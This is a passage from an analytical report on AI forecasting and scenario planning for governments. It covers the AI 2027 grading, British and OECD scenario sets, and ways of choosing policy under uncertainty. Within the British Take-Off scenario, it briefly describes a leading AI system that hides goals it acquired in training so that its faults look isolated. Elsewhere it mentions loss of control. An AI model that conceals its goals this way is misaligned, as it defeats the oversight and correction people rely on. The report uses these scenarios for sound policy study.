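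Kokotajlo estimated a speed of 2 today, a speed of 20 at the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the date around May 2028. But the date depends heavily on today's speed, which nobody has measured well. A study by METR found a speed between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of about 4 in April. With the other numbers unchanged, starting from 4 gives autumn 2027, and starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030.

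Kokotajlo was struck that this method gave him nearly the same date as two others, one based on the length of coding tasks and the other on company revenue. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three, and he and his colleagues concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They also now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a government that expects or is considering regulation should treat their dates as conditional on that assumption.

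### How the early chapters compare with events

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares real progress with the storyline's dates. The forecasters estimate how fast the world is moving along the predicted path and adjust the later dates accordingly. In February 2026 they put the pace at about 65 percent of what they had predicted. At that pace, the events the story sets in December 2027, 32 months after its publication, would instead come 49 months after it (32 ÷ 0.65), in about May 2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the forecasters moved the end of the takeoff to mid-2030.

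The results varied widely by measure. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, Kokotajlo and colleagues had expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. The leading American companies were within about two months of one another, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain's competitors were three to nine months behind it. If the graders had averaged individual predictions rather than categories, the overall pace would have been 75 percent of the predicted pace. They preferred categories because almost half of the predictions were about computing power.

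By August 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. They thought the chapter for early 2026, on automated coding, matched events very well. The chapter for mid-2026 was less accurate. In it, China's leaders merge the country's AI research into a single effort and build a vast computing centre beside a nuclear power station, but there was no sign of either. Kokotajlo and colleagues had been about right that Chinese models would be six months behind, but they had overestimated security at American companies and public attention to AI.

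FutureSearch, a forecasting company, studied the timeline models before publication and expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. But a year later, one of its forecasters found many details of the story "scarily close to our reality". In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred.

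The scenario's good record so far supports its early part more than the rest. For 2025 and 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues mainly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the story depends on AI greatly speeding up AI research, which they said was much harder to predict. Even if progress continued at 80 percent of the predicted pace until December 2026, that speedup could still stall, and the pace would be almost no evidence of whether Agent-4's successors would obey people.

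### A storyline that stops at tools

Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote a different kind of storyline for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes emerging technologies. In their Tool AI pathway, people choose to build powerful systems with limited agency, which assist them instead of acting independently, to gain many of the benefits expected from AGI without building it. The two interviewed experts, including Korinek and Aguirre, and revised the story after several rounds of comments. A companion story describes a decentralised world that prioritises defensive technologies.

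Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted to predict what would happen, and said they were not recommending it. Petrini and Erkers wrote the Tool AI story to make a neglected possibility concrete, and they claim only that it is plausible under certain conditions. Evidence that companies are racing to build agents makes this story less probable, but does not show that it would be a bad future. A government could still use the story to work out which laws that future would require.

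The main difficulty is how long such restraint could last. One company that gave its tools more autonomy might take customers from all the others, so a believable version has to explain what stops it. A member of the Foresight Institute project wrote that people seemed to see Tool AI mostly as a temporary solution that would give society time to prepare and leave open the option of building AGI later. Like Aguirre's tool AI, the systems in the story might reach the general level.

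### The probability of a long story

Adding an event to a story often makes it feel more probable, even though the addition can never raise the probability of the whole story. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a test of 115 professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul. Some of the analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together.

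The average estimate for the invasion and suspension together should have been lower than the average for the suspension alone, because the suspension happens whenever both events do. Each analyst saw only one version, so no analyst contradicted himself. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, as storylines repeatedly do for the events they describe, and readers who had not thought of a reason themselves found the longer account more convincing.

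If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Someone who agreed with every step might easily think the ending was likely. Kokotajlo acknowledged this to Collier, saying that a fully developed story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and that its author is certain to get many things wrong.

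Defenders of storylines reply that steps are often correlated. This matters if 80 percent is the chance of each step considered separately. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that AI research is easy to automate, in which case each of the ten steps has a 96 percent chance, and a 25 percent chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 32 percent chance. The overall chance of each step is still 0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.32, or 80 percent, but the chance of all ten is 0.75 × 0.96¹⁰ + 0.25 × 0.32¹⁰, or about 50 percent. If the forecaster had already allowed for the earlier steps when giving each figure, the correlation is included and the chance of all ten remains 11 percent.

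Another reply is that many paths can lead to similar endings. For example, people could lose control of a later system even if China never steals Agent-2. Suppose one story has an 11 percent chance and eight others have a 5 percent chance each. If at most one of the nine can happen and all end the same way, together they give that ending a 51 percent chance. This is a good reason not to dismiss a danger because one detail is wrong. But anyone who relies on this argument also has to estimate the other paths, including those that end better, and a single storyline contains no evidence about them. The conditional trees of McCaslin and colleagues suit this better because they show how much each event would change the probability of the outcome.

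### Testing a policy by writing its story

Storylines can also expose weak policies. In "scenario scrutiny", a policy's supporters try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. They keep asking what happens next and whether anyone in the story is neglecting an obvious way to serve their own interests. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* distinguishes this test of a single plan from scenario planning, which explores several futures.

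In one of its examples, a government might plan to retrain office workers when AI reaches the general level, because workers displaced by earlier machines moved into new jobs. Anyone who writes out the story has to specify which jobs the office workers move into, and the same AI may soon do those jobs or help to build robots that can. "Winning the race" against China has a similar problem. If the United States gets AGI a year before China, the writer has to specify what the United States does with that year, which the slogan leaves open.

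The AI Futures Project found a gap in its own plans while writing its next scenario. Its writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder, but they realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added an earlier crash programme to develop it. The project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produced a podcast about it, describe the plan as a proposal and not a prediction.

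The finance ministry could test its capital tax by writing a story about what happens after the tax is introduced. Suppose parliament passes the tax in 2034 and AI companies move their profits abroad in response. The ministry might then add a minimum tax agreed with other countries, but one small country gains by refusing to sign. If nobody can continue the story without assuming that this country ignores its own interests, the ministry has found the part of its plan that needs the most work.

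Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. AI Futures Project compares the test to asking a construction firm for a blueprint, which helps a client reject bad bids but is not enough to justify awarding the contract. An author who wants a policy to succeed can usually invent a world in which it does, so a reader should ask how far that world departs from the most likely one. The project also acknowledges that a scenario does not show which of its details are well founded. It adds that a scenario's writers may become too attached to it, since people judge events to be more likely when they can easily imagine them.

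A policy's failure in a scenario can also be misleading. The project argues that making AI companies legally liable for harm would do little once OpenBrain had to choose between continuing with a dangerous system and losing its lead to China. That is convincing for the world of Agent-4, but liability could still prevent ordinary accidents and misuse at the assistant level. Failure in one story is therefore a reason to identify where a policy works, and only sometimes a reason to abandon it.

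### Experiments on scenario exercises

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether scenario exercises improved experts' judgement. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he described experiments in which specialists estimated the probabilities of broad outcomes for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and for Japan, and then imagined in more detail how each could come about. The exercise led many of them to raise their estimates for so many outcomes that the totals exceeded 100 percent, although only one of the outcomes could happen.

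Imagining scenarios raised probability estimates most among the flexible thinkers whose forecasts were otherwise the most accurate. They were good at imagining how almost anything might happen, and each account they imagined made its outcome seem more likely. An expert might start with 50, 30 and 20 percent for three futures and, after imagining each one in detail, end with 60, 45 and 40. Scaling these to total 100 gives about 41, 31 and 28 percent. The estimates are now closer together, although the expert has learned no new facts.

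Probability totals above 100 percent would help explain why some planners refuse to assign probabilities to scenarios. But Tetlock's result doesn't imply that planners should avoid scenarios, since someone who was too sure of one future might benefit if scenarios brought their estimates for different futures closer together. The experts could also have avoided the excess by checking their totals.

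Later experiments looked at decisions instead of probabilities. In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported one that compared scenario planning with traditional strategic-planning tools among management students. Scenario planning improved the measured quality of their decisions and reduced the framing effect, which is the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. However, the students had no careers or budgets at stake, so the benefit might be smaller in a ministry.

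In field experiments published in 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked freight transport experts to judge long-term infrastructure investments before and after using scenarios. The scenarios did not consistently raise or lower the experts' confidence. Experts tended to think better of an investment if it would be useful in the scenario they had considered, and worse of it if it would not. Those who used several scenarios also moved towards more flexible investments. An official who reads only one AI storyline may therefore come to favour whatever would work in it, and reading several contrasting storylines should reduce that risk.

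These findings are largely compatible. Imagining a future makes it seem more likely and gives it more influence over decisions, which is harmful if people imagine only one future but can be useful if it draws their attention to futures they had been ignoring. None of the three studies followed organisations for years to see whether those that used scenarios achieved better results.

In 2020 Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed a way to keep scenarios imaginative while correcting their effect on probability judgements. Planners would write several contrasting futures and derive from each some questions that events will answer fairly soon. Forecasters would assign probabilities to the possible answers, and the actual answers would show which future the world was approaching. Suppose the finance ministry thinks a large fall in vacancies for junior office staff by 2028 has a 70 percent chance in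 its rapid scenario and a 20 percent chance in its slow one. If the fall happens, the odds of the rapid scenario relative to the slow one become 3.5 times what they were. The ministry can make this comparison without assuming that the two scenarios cover every possible future.

Some AI projects have adopted parts of this idea. The Foresight Institute published questions on Metaculus about milestones in its two stories, with $5,000 in prizes for the best comments. Kokotajlo and colleagues grade their own chapters. Sarma and colleagues want governments to combine forecasting with scenario planning, and think senior officials will have to direct the work because it seldom happens otherwise. These efforts can improve forecasts about AI, but they don't measure how reading a scenario changes people's judgement.

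No published controlled experiment appears to measure this effect for AI scenarios. The closest evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise in which superforecasters gave a higher average probability of extinction after working through combinations of events. Part of that rise may be the kind of inflation that Tetlock found, but the exercise had no comparison group to test this.

A proper test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign officials to read one detailed storyline, several contrasting storylines, or a plain summary of the same evidence. Each group would forecast AI developments over the next year and choose among several policies. A year later, the researchers could see which group had forecast best and whether those who read the single storyline had been too confident in it.

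## Scenario sets made by and for governments

The British government published sets of AI scenarios in 2025 and 2026, and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, published one in February 2026. Think tanks and futures researchers have written others for officials to use. Most of these sets sort futures by how capable AI becomes, but they differ in how easily a reader can separate the effects of capability from those of politics, safety and adoption.

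### Two British sets

Civil servants quickly wrote the first British set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), to inform the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. They consulted more than 70 experts and chose five critical uncertainties: how capable AI would be, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how much people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. They gave each uncertainty two extreme values, which made 32 combinations. The UK government later explained that morphological analysis cut these to 13, and that experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

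None of the five scenarios chosen by vote scored above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation, so departments could not use them to test a policy against a world in which countries worked closely together. This was partly deliberate. The Government Office for Science left out largely favourable futures because most of the experts thought good outcomes would require government action, and it wanted departments to add that action themselves.

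The report is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025. For the second set, published in June 2026, the government kept the method but rewrote the stories. It made job losses a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption, because firms can use AI widely without replacing many workers. It also added a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth. In the first set, a world full of moderately capable open models scored 3 for capability. The most similar scenario in the new set scores 1, because the government now regards that world as a slowdown.

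| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means that many developers compete and the public can use the best models. A high score for displacement means that AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them. These scores come from the government's narratives, which differ slightly in places from its charts and annex. The capability scores of 1, 3 and 5 stand for three trajectories that correspond closely to the assistant, general and superintelligent levels.

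In Slow Burn, shortages of computing power and specialised data slow progress after 2028, and a fall in AI share prices that year temporarily holds back the economy. AI works as well as a competent assistant on clearly defined tasks. Liability rules and public opposition limit its use, so job losses mostly affect junior staff. AI is equally capable in Open Frontier, but the models anyone can download are nearly as good as the best private ones. Small firms adapt them cheaply and growth picks up, while criminals use them for automated cyberattacks that last for weeks.

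In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents push developers to improve safety, and Britain's allies agree on shared standards but cannot be sure every country complies. A shortage of computing power slows automation and gives workers time to adjust. The government describes a boom in which the economy grows by up to a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9 percent a year. That is far below the 18 percent in Korinek and Suh's AGI simulations.

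Transformation Economy is the scenario closest to what the finance ministry in the earlier examples fears. Two American companies supply most users, and much of the profit leaves Britain. Unemployed workers spend less, which cancels nearly all the growth that AI would otherwise bring. Revenue from wage taxes falls and welfare spending rises.

In Take-Off, the American government and its leading AI companies form a partnership that controls the best systems. Britain and other close intelligence allies get limited access several months later, and the public gets access several months after that. The leading system has acquired goals of its own during training and hides them. Its faults look like isolated incidents and each repair seems to work, so people dismiss the warnings.

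Unemployment is higher in Take-Off than in Transformation Economy, but growth is rapid because the owners of capital spend and invest enough to make up for what workers no longer buy. The difference in growth between the two scenarios therefore comes partly from an assumption about spending, as well as from more capable AI. A treasury could test this by assuming that the owners of capital in Transformation Economy have the same spending habits.

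The UK government recommends that departments use the scenarios to work backwards from a preferred future, to test policies, and to see how a shock would affect a plan. Its one detailed example comes from the Department of Health and Social Care, which assumed that AI would be highly capable and asked how the health service should deploy and govern it. The department kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended each further into the future, and refined them after interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and others.

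This saved effort but removed two useful tests. A health service that trained fewer radiologists because it expected AI to replace them would be short of staff in Slow Burn. Open Frontier combines modest AI with frequent cyberattacks, and hospitals are a common target.

### Nine scales of ability

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) took a narrower approach for the OECD in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describing what AI might be able to do and largely leaving readers to work out its effects on society. They score AI on nine scales. Seven are for language, vision, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, memory (which includes learning) and metacognition. The other two are for handling objects and for working as an independent robot in natural surroundings. Each scale runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human ability. The OECD gave the best systems of late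 2024 a 2 or a 3 on every scale.

In the first scenario, Progress Stalls, those scores are unchanged in 2030. In Progress Slows, language rises from 3 to 4, while social interaction, problem solving and metacognition rise from 2 to 3. In Progress Continues, every score is 4 except social interaction and the two physical scales, which are 3. In Progress Accelerates, the two physical scales reach 4 and everything else reaches 5.

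Hobbs and colleagues compare each path to an older technology. The speed of passenger aircraft levelled off after 1960. Antibiotic discovery slowed once researchers had found the antibiotics that were easy to find. Computer chips kept doubling in power for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster and faster.

The scenarios also include estimates of the longest software task that AI could complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by the time an expert would need. The record was 137 minutes and had been doubling about every seven months. In the stalled scenario, it doubles once more, to about four hours. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the one before, and the record reaches two days by mid-2030. If the doubling time stays at seven months, it reaches 24 days. In Progress Accelerates, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before,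 and AI can complete tasks that would take an expert more than a month.

Hobbs and colleagues call the 10 percent figure relatively arbitrary, and the date depends heavily on it. If each doubling came 30 percent faster than the last, AI would reach the level of Progress Accelerates in 2027, while at 3 percent it could do so in 2034. The formula also cannot hold indefinitely. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes nine-tenths as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70 months.

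Because AI may also advance unevenly, each scenario has two variants.

| Main scenario | Variant | Scores that change |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | AI as a narrow tool | Problem solving rises from 2 to 3 |
| Progress Stalls | Simple AI agents | Metacognition rises from 2 to 3 |
| Progress Slows | Simple robots | Both physical scales rise from 2 to 3 |
| Progress Slows | Socially limited AI | Social interaction falls from 3 to 2 |
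| Progress Continues | Forgetful AI | Memory and problem solving fall from 4 to 3, social interaction from 3 to 2 |
| Progress Continues | Digital-only AI | Vision falls from 4 to 3, both physical scales from 3 to 2 |
| Progress Accelerates | AGI | Both physical scales rise from 4 to 5 |
| Progress Accelerates | Superintelligence | Both physical scales rise from 4 to 5, and all others exceed 5 |

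The narrow tool and the simple agent each add one point to the stalled scenario, so they have the same average score. The narrow tool is better at problems in fields such as mathematics but cannot link tasks together to reach a larger goal. The simple agent is better at judging its own progress, so it can do simple computer work without help. The agent is probably the greater threat to the finance ministry's wage-tax receipts.

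The scales are less useful at the top. The AGI variant requires human-level physical skill, so Progress Accelerates falls short of it, although its cognitive scores meet the definition of the general level. For superintelligence, a score above 5 could describe either a system slightly better than people or one that could outplan a government.

The experts the OECD team consulted expected AI abilities in line with the Progress Slows or Progress Continues scenario, but all of them considered a wide range of scenarios plausible.

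### Separating the level from the outcome

The OECD scenarios describe little except AI's abilities, so readers are unlikely to assume that a particular outcome is part of a capability level. But a ministry that uses the scenarios has to work out the outcomes itself, and it may imagine only one for each level.

The British set supplies outcomes, with two scenarios at each of the lower levels but only one, Take-Off, at the superintelligent level. Take-Off also has the lowest possible score for security. If the finance ministry tested its capital tax in Take-Off and found that it collected nothing, the cause might be that AI outperforms every expert, or that a system with hidden goals controls the payment network. Testing the tax in a sixth scenario, with scores of 5 for capability and 4 for security, could show which. If the tax worked there, the problem would be the loss of control and not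 the capability itself.

The first British set came closer to allowing this comparison. Two of its scenarios scored 5 for capability but 1 and 4 for safety. The government merged them in 2026 because they overlapped, and gave the merged scenario a safety score of 1. The original pair was still an imperfect comparison, because their scores also differed by four points for access and three for use.

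The two British scenarios for general-level AI have a similar weakness. Officials can see that AI at this level might bring either stable employment or mass unemployment, but the scenarios differ on all five of the other scores, so officials can't tell how much each factor contributes. A department could learn more by changing one factor at a time. For instance, it might keep everything in Transformation Economy except the dominance of two American companies and ask whether unemployment would still rise.

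A scenario set can separate capability level from outcome by giving each scenario two endings. *The future of AI*, published in 2025 by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, does this for five scenarios: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-Off. In Big AI, a few American companies dominate, and their AI agents are very capable but still need supervision. In one ending, a European developer trains a competitive model. European regulators then resist American lobbying, and only one of the five big American companies leaves. In the other ending, Europe has no good alternative, and the companies start suspending services across the European Union during a dispute over regulation. AI has similar abilities in both endings, so comparing them shows how much a second supplier could matter.

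Paired endings work only if both assume the same level of AI capability. In Plateau, a leading company makes one last, enormous training run in 2027. In the hopeful ending, the run brings only modest gains, and AI becomes a cheap and useful tool. In the other ending, the run succeeds, a rival releases an open model of similar ability, and hackers use modified copies for a wave of attacks. The better outcome may result simply from weaker AI, so this pair has the same flaw as Britain's Take-Off.

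Planners can also build in an outcome through the combinations they choose. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine yes-or-no ones, which give 512 combinations. It discarded some because they seemed less useful to policymakers, even if they were plausible. For example, it left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. This kept the set short, but readers cannot use it to judge whether open models are dangerous, because every scenario with powerful open models also includes large-scale misuse.

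The Millennium Project based its scenarios on governance rather than capability. It questioned 55 AI leaders about the move to AGI, asked 335 people about possible responses in a second round, and then wrote five scenarios about how the world might govern AGI. These scenarios can help officials compare institutions, while the OECD's would help them decide what those institutions might face. But the project defines super AI as independent of human control, so no form of governance can succeed at that level.

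### Playing out the decisions

The British scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that departments can test their own policies in them. Other governments and companies would respond to those policies, but a written scenario is fixed and cannot show their responses. In role-play exercises, like those that informed *AI 2027*, players can respond to each other's choices.

Intelligence Rising is a role-play game about competition to develop advanced AI. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported in 2024 on 43 games that facilitators had run over four years. Races between players tended to make the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements, but these came under strain. Protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage was often critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The facilitators concluded that international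 cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

These observations are good evidence of the pressures players feel, but weaker evidence of what real governments would do. The organisers wrote the rules, including how quickly AI advances and how much a lead is worth, and those rules affect whether players gain by racing. The facilitators also had no comparison group. A useful check would be to run the same game with a smaller reward for being first and see whether agreements last longer.

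Discussion workshops are simpler to run. One in Canada in March 2025 had about 30 participants. A group that size can find gaps in a scenario or plan, but its views don't reliably show what experts in general believe. Participants can also promise to cooperate without facing a rival who breaks the agreement, which can happen to players in a game.

### Assumptions that 2026 has overtaken

Hobbs and colleagues used information available up to October 2025, and their stalled scenario was out of date by the month they published it. It limits AI in 2030 to software tasks of about four hours, at a 50 percent success rate. The UK government cites a METR measurement of 12 hours at the same success rate for February 2026.

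Progress on this test was faster than in any of the OECD's scenarios. The task length rose from 137 minutes to 12 hours, or about 2.4 doublings, in less than a year. At one doubling every seven months, that would take 17 months, and even in Progress Accelerates it would take about 15. The British report contains a similar mismatch. It gives a doubling time of about seven months, but also gives task lengths of 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, which is about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one every three months.

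The test covers clearly specified software tasks, and AI still fails half of those of the stated length. It is therefore poor evidence about how well AI would run a tax office. It also doesn't rule out a stall, since progress could still stop tomorrow. But a scenario in which progress stalls should now start from the systems of late 2026. The OECD's scores for Progress Stalls describe the systems of late 2024, so a ministry that reused them would be planning for weaker AI than its staff can already buy.

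Britain's lowest trajectory is also quickly becoming outdated. In it, AI of 2030 can do digital tasks that would take an experienced person days. AI can already do some tasks that take a person twelve hours, or a day and a half of work. The government also expects AI on this trajectory to be poor at producing novel insights, which is doubtful in fields where a computer can check the answer. By 2025, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, had found new solutions to longstanding mathematical problems, according to Hobbs and colleagues. The rest of the trajectory has been more accurate. Its AI struggles with open-ended work and needs occasional human help, much like the models that Epoch AI tested on its own staff's tasks in late 2026.

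The dates in Plateau have also turned out to be wrong. In that scenario, progress levels off by late 2026 because developers run short of good data and investors lose interest. In November 2026, however, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate. The Centre for Future Generations had stopped adding material in April 2025 and warned that even a month or two could change the picture substantially.

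AI adoption has grown more slowly than AI capability. The UK government reports that about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, more than double the share in late 2023. It also reports that fewer than a third of employees in those firms used it. If the share of firms doubled again by 2030, it would reach about half, as in Augmented Growth. Transformation Economy and Take-Off require most firms to use AI.

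None of the five British scenarios covers a future in which capability keeps rising but adoption stays below half. Every scenario at the general level or above scores at least 4 for adoption, because the government generally assumed that firms would use more capable systems more. It acknowledges that laws, habits or limited access could prevent this. The finance ministry should add a scenario with high capability and low adoption, since wage-tax receipts might then hold up for years after AI became capable of replacing office workers.

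Events so far provide much less evidence about outcomes at higher capability levels. For example, fast progress on software tasks makes the AI capability described in Take-Off more plausible, but it does not show that such a system would hide its goals or that governments would ignore the warnings.

### Evidence of influence on policy

The UK government says that departments have used the first set widely to test policies and that it is in regular demand. Thirteen government bodies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, contributed to workshops for the second set. But the government doesn't name any policy that anyone adopted, changed or dropped because of the scenarios. The health department's example describes how it adapted and refined the scenarios but doesn't mention any decision.

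The scenarios may still have had an effect, since officials seldom publish their reasons for abandoning an early plan and the second set is only six months old. But "widely used" could mean that departments changed their budgets or only that they held workshops, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for another set.

The OECD's work has a clearer effect on other research. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* notes that the paper by Hobbs and colleagues contributed to the safety assessment in the International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Governments read that review, but contributing to it is not the same as influencing a government decision. Hobbs and colleagues also received input from the review's writers and interviewed Bengio, among other experts, for their paper.

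The same people often advise on several sets. Hobbs and Docherty contributed to the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, and Hobbs also advised on or reviewed the second British set. That set's account of general-level AI closely follows the OECD's wording. The Centre also cites the first British set in support of its method. Officials who find similar futures in all three should not treat those sets as independent judgements.

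Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what they heard. Neither Britain nor the OECD gives a comparable figure for its AI scenarios. A department could produce one with little effort by writing down its plan before a scenario exercise, recording each change afterwards with the reason for it, and checking a year later which changes were still in place.

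## Choosing policies when the level is unknown

A government that has tested its plans against several scenarios still has to choose a plan. Usually no plan does best in every scenario, because a policy that helps at one capability level can do harm at another. People who agree on the scenarios, and even on their probabilities, can still choose different policies because they disagree about how much weight to give an unlikely disaster.

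### One table, three choices

Suppose the government that must decide by 2028 how to regulate the most capable AI has three options. Under light rules, companies only have to publish safety information. Staged rules add tests and restrictions as AI becomes more capable. Under strict licensing, nobody may train a leading model without permission. Officials think AI has a 50 percent chance of staying at the assistant level, a 35 percent chance of stopping at the general level and a 15 percent chance of becoming superintelligent. They score each policy at each level, using positive numbers for net benefit and negative ones for net harm. All the numbers are invented.

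| Policy | Assistant | General | Superintelligent | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 10 | 2 | −40 | −0.3 | 40 |
| Staged rules | 8 | 6 | −10 | 4.6 | 10 |
| Strict licensing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2.9 | 7 |

Officials who plan only for the most likely level, assistants, choose light rules, which score 10 at that level. This is reasonable when a wrong guess does little harm or the government can change course quickly. But here the guess has a 50 percent chance of being wrong, and the worst mistake loses 40 points.

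The expected value of staged rules is 0.5 × 8 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.15 × (−10), or 4.6, which is higher than for either alternative. Officials can sensibly rely on expected value if they have good reasons for their probabilities and can absorb the losses, as an oil company can when it drills many wells. But a society goes through the arrival of superintelligence only once, so later gains may never make up for a disaster.

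Regret is the gap between a policy's score at a level and the best score any available policy achieves there. If AI stays at the assistant level, a government with strict licensing scores 3 when it could have scored 10, so its regret is 7. Its regret is 2 at the general level and 0 at the superintelligent level. Across the same three levels, staged rules have regrets of 2, 0 and 10, and light rules have regrets of 0, 4 and 40. Officials who want to minimize their largest possible regret therefore choose strict licensing.

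Minimising regret requires no probabilities, so it suits deep uncertainty or a cabinet that cannot agree on the odds. However, the result can depend on a level that has almost no chance of occurring, or on an option that nobody wants. Suppose an official adds a fourth policy, subsidies with no rules, which scores 14, −5 and −60. The best score at the assistant level is now 14, so the largest regret of strict licensing rises to 11. The largest regret of staged rules stays at 10, so they become the choice even though neither policy's scores have changed.

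The best policy can stay the same across a wide range of probabilities. If officials keep the probabilities of the other two levels in the same proportion, strict licensing overtakes staged rules in expected value only when the chance of superintelligence reaches about 27 percent. Forecasters A and B, who gave it 15 and 5 percent in the earlier example, would both choose staged rules. B thinks superintelligence is about 3.3 times as dangerous as A does, but they would still agree if B changed the −10 to −33 to reflect this. They can choose a policy without settling that dispute unless one of them changes their estimates a great deal.

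A robust policy does acceptably in every scenario considered, though it may be best in none. Officials have to decide what counts as acceptable. If they can tolerate a score as low as −10, staged rules and strict licensing are both robust, and they can choose staged rules, which have the higher expected value. If they can tolerate nothing below −5, only strict licensing is robust.

### Changing course when a trigger occurs

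The government can change its policy later. For example, it could begin with staged rules and pass a law that imposes strict licensing if a trigger occurs. Suppose the trigger has an 80 percent chance of working in time if AI is heading for superintelligence, and a 10 percent chance of causing a false alarm otherwise. The average score of staged rules would improve from −10 to −2 at the superintelligent level and fall slightly at the other two, to 7.5 and 5.8. Their expected value would rise from 4.6 to about 5.5. Starting with light rules would be worse even with a trigger that never failed, which would give light rules an expected value of 5.7 and staged rules 6.1.

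Sarma and colleagues, who see forecasts as material for scenarios, recommend that governments also agree on observable events that would make them reconsider their plans. The two they suggest are AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume AGI is a long way off.

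Both triggers need more precise definitions. Two working weeks are 80 hours, which is about 2.7 doublings from the 12-hour task length that METR measured in February 2026. If the task length has doubled every three months since then, AI passed two weeks in about October 2026. If it doubles every seven months, AI will get there in about September 2027. But these lengths assume a 50 percent success rate, and a government might reasonably decide not to count a system that fails half the time. If a trigger doesn't state the required success rate, officials will have to argue about it when they should be acting.

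The share of AI research done by AI is harder to observe. The companies are best placed to measure it, but Sarma and colleagues point out that each may hesitate to publish the figure for fear of competitors and regulators. Without a law requiring companies to report it, a government that used this trigger would depend on voluntary disclosure by the companies it meant to restrain.

Sarma and colleagues also warn against tying such indicators to a fixed response. AI has passed professional examinations and scored near the maximum on tests that researchers expected to remain difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People find thresholds hard to specify in advance and dispute their importance when AI reaches them. Sarma and colleagues would therefore use thresholds to start a review. A false alarm would then do less harm, but a review can take months and end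 in no decision. A government could combine the two approaches by introducing licensing automatically when AI reaches a threshold and letting it lapse after six months unless parliament renews it.

Some policies need no trigger because they are useful whenever AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues list technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, continuous monitoring of their abilities, and forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only if AGI arrives at a particular time. Imposing strict safety requirements now makes sense if AGI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it is not. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state their assumptions about timing openly, so that everyone knows which policies to reconsider when the evidence changes.

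Sarma and colleagues accept that governments should prepare security measures for the earliest date, because preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. They don't apply this reasoning to every policy. Early regulation can burden small firms more than large ones and discourage research, and nobody can measure how many inventions are lost as a result.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies have also made conditional commitments. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set capability thresholds and the safeguards that models beyond each threshold would need. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar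 frameworks within months.

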